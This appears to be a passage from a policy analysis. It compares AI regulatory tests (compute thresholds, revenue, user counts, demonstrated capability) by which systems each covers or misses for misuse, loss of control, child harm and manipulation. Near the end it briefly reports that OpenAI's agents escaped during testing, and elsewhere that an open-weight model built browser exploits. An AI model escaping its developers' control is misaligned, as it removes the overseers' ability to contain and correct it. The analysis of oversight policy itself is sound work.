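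Evo 2's capability is also uncertain, because nobody has publicly shown that it can design a virus that infects people, animals or plants. Its developers left those viruses out of the training data. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. A larger version of Evo 2 might not fall under California's law either, because the law covers only models designed for general output, and Evo 2 produces only DNA.

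Under the EU test, Meta remains the provider of the companion app's model because the app maker's fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's distillation also falls below that threshold.

### The worst mistakes each test makes

Some of the worst mistakes involve systems outside the eight. The table gives the harm for which each mistake matters most.

| Test | Worst wrong inclusion | Worst wrong omission |
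|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 | Grok 4, for catastrophic misuse | Claude Opus 4.8, for loss of control |
| Over 10^25 | Veo 2, for loss of control | Evo 2, for catastrophic misuse |
| Over 10^23 with generation | Qwen3-1.7B, for catastrophic misuse | Meta's recommender, for manipulation |
| Every LLM | Llama 3.2 1B, for loss of control | Evo 2, for catastrophic misuse |
| Over $500 million revenue and 10^26 | Grok 4, for catastrophic misuse | A laboratory with a model above 10^26 and no revenue, for loss of control |
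| Demonstrated dangerous capability | A tool that finds flaws in its owner's software, for catastrophic misuse | The companion app, for harm to a child |
| 45 million users | Wikipedia, for manipulation | The companion app, for harm to a child |

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI estimates. Yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Stronger models have appeared since, so examining Grok 4 closely would now do little to prevent an attack. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicted this problem, warning that a fixed threshold would keep flagging older, inefficient models. Including Grok 4 is a cheap mistake under SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

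Google's Veo 2 generates video. Epoch has no direct figure for its training compute but lists it as probably above 10^25 operations, based on the quality of its videos and Google's resources. A video generator is very unlikely to escape its developer's control, so applying rules against that to Veo 2 would serve little purpose. It would make sense for rules against manipulation to cover it, because convincing fake video can mislead many people.

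A capability test can also miss a dangerous model because nobody has examined it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Before that experiment, regulators applying a law based on demonstrated ability would not have had this evidence against the model. The "No" for the distilled model in the results table has the same weakness.

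### How the ranking changes with the harm

To rank the tests, one has to decide which of the eight systems each kind of law ought to cover. These choices are debatable, but reasonable ones are:

- catastrophic misuse: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Evo 2;
- loss of control: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8;
- harm to a child: both of those assistants, Meta's recommender and the companion app;
- manipulation of many people: GPT-6 Astra, because of ChatGPT's huge audience, and Meta's recommender.

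The next table shows how many systems each test misses and how many it covers needlessly, assuming the answers in the results table are correct.

| Test | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Harm to a child | Manipulation of many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 | 2 missed | 1 missed | 3 missed | 1 missed |
| Over 10^25 | 1 missed | None | 2 missed | 1 missed, 1 extra |
| Over 10^23 with generation | 1 missed, 1 extra | 1 extra | 2 missed, 1 extra | 1 missed, 2 extra |
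| Every LLM | 1 missed, 3 extra | 3 extra | 1 missed, 2 extra | 1 missed, 4 extra |
| Over $500 million revenue and 10^26 | 2 missed | 1 missed | 3 missed | 1 missed |
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | 1 missed | None | 2 missed | 1 missed, 1 extra |
| 45 million users | 2 missed, 1 extra | 1 missed, 1 extra | 2 missed | None |

If missing a system that should be covered is worse than covering one needlessly, the rule based on user count ranks last for catastrophic misuse and loss of control but first for manipulation. A rule covering every LLM ranks first for protecting children and last for manipulation.

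The 10^25 threshold and the capability test get the same result on catastrophic misuse because both miss Evo 2. The capability test is still better, because a convincing demonstration of Evo 2's capability would bring it under the law. A general compute threshold could cover Evo 2 only if legislators lowered it to about 2 × 10^24, which would also cover the distilled model and many others like it.

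The same two tests do equally well on loss of control, but compute has an advantage here because developers can estimate it before training. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a law that depended on the final results would have applied too late.

No single test covers everything that might harm a child. The rule for every LLM covers the companion app but not the recommender, while the user-count test covers the recommender but not the companion app. Together they cover all four systems and add only the phone model and the distilled model, neither of which is a product in itself. Limiting the LLM rule to companion chatbots would probably exclude those two.

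The user-count rule classifies all eight systems correctly on manipulation, but only if the EU's rules for ChatGPT's search service also cover its conversations. The 10^26 threshold comes second only because it covers so few systems. It misses the recommender, which may influence more people than the other seven systems combined.

The advantage of the 10^25 threshold over the 10^26 threshold depends on one uncertain figure, the training compute of Claude Opus 4.8. If training it took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov first guessed, the two thresholds would score the same for every harm. McCandlish's statement makes it likely that some frontier model belongs in that row, even if Opus 4.8 does not.
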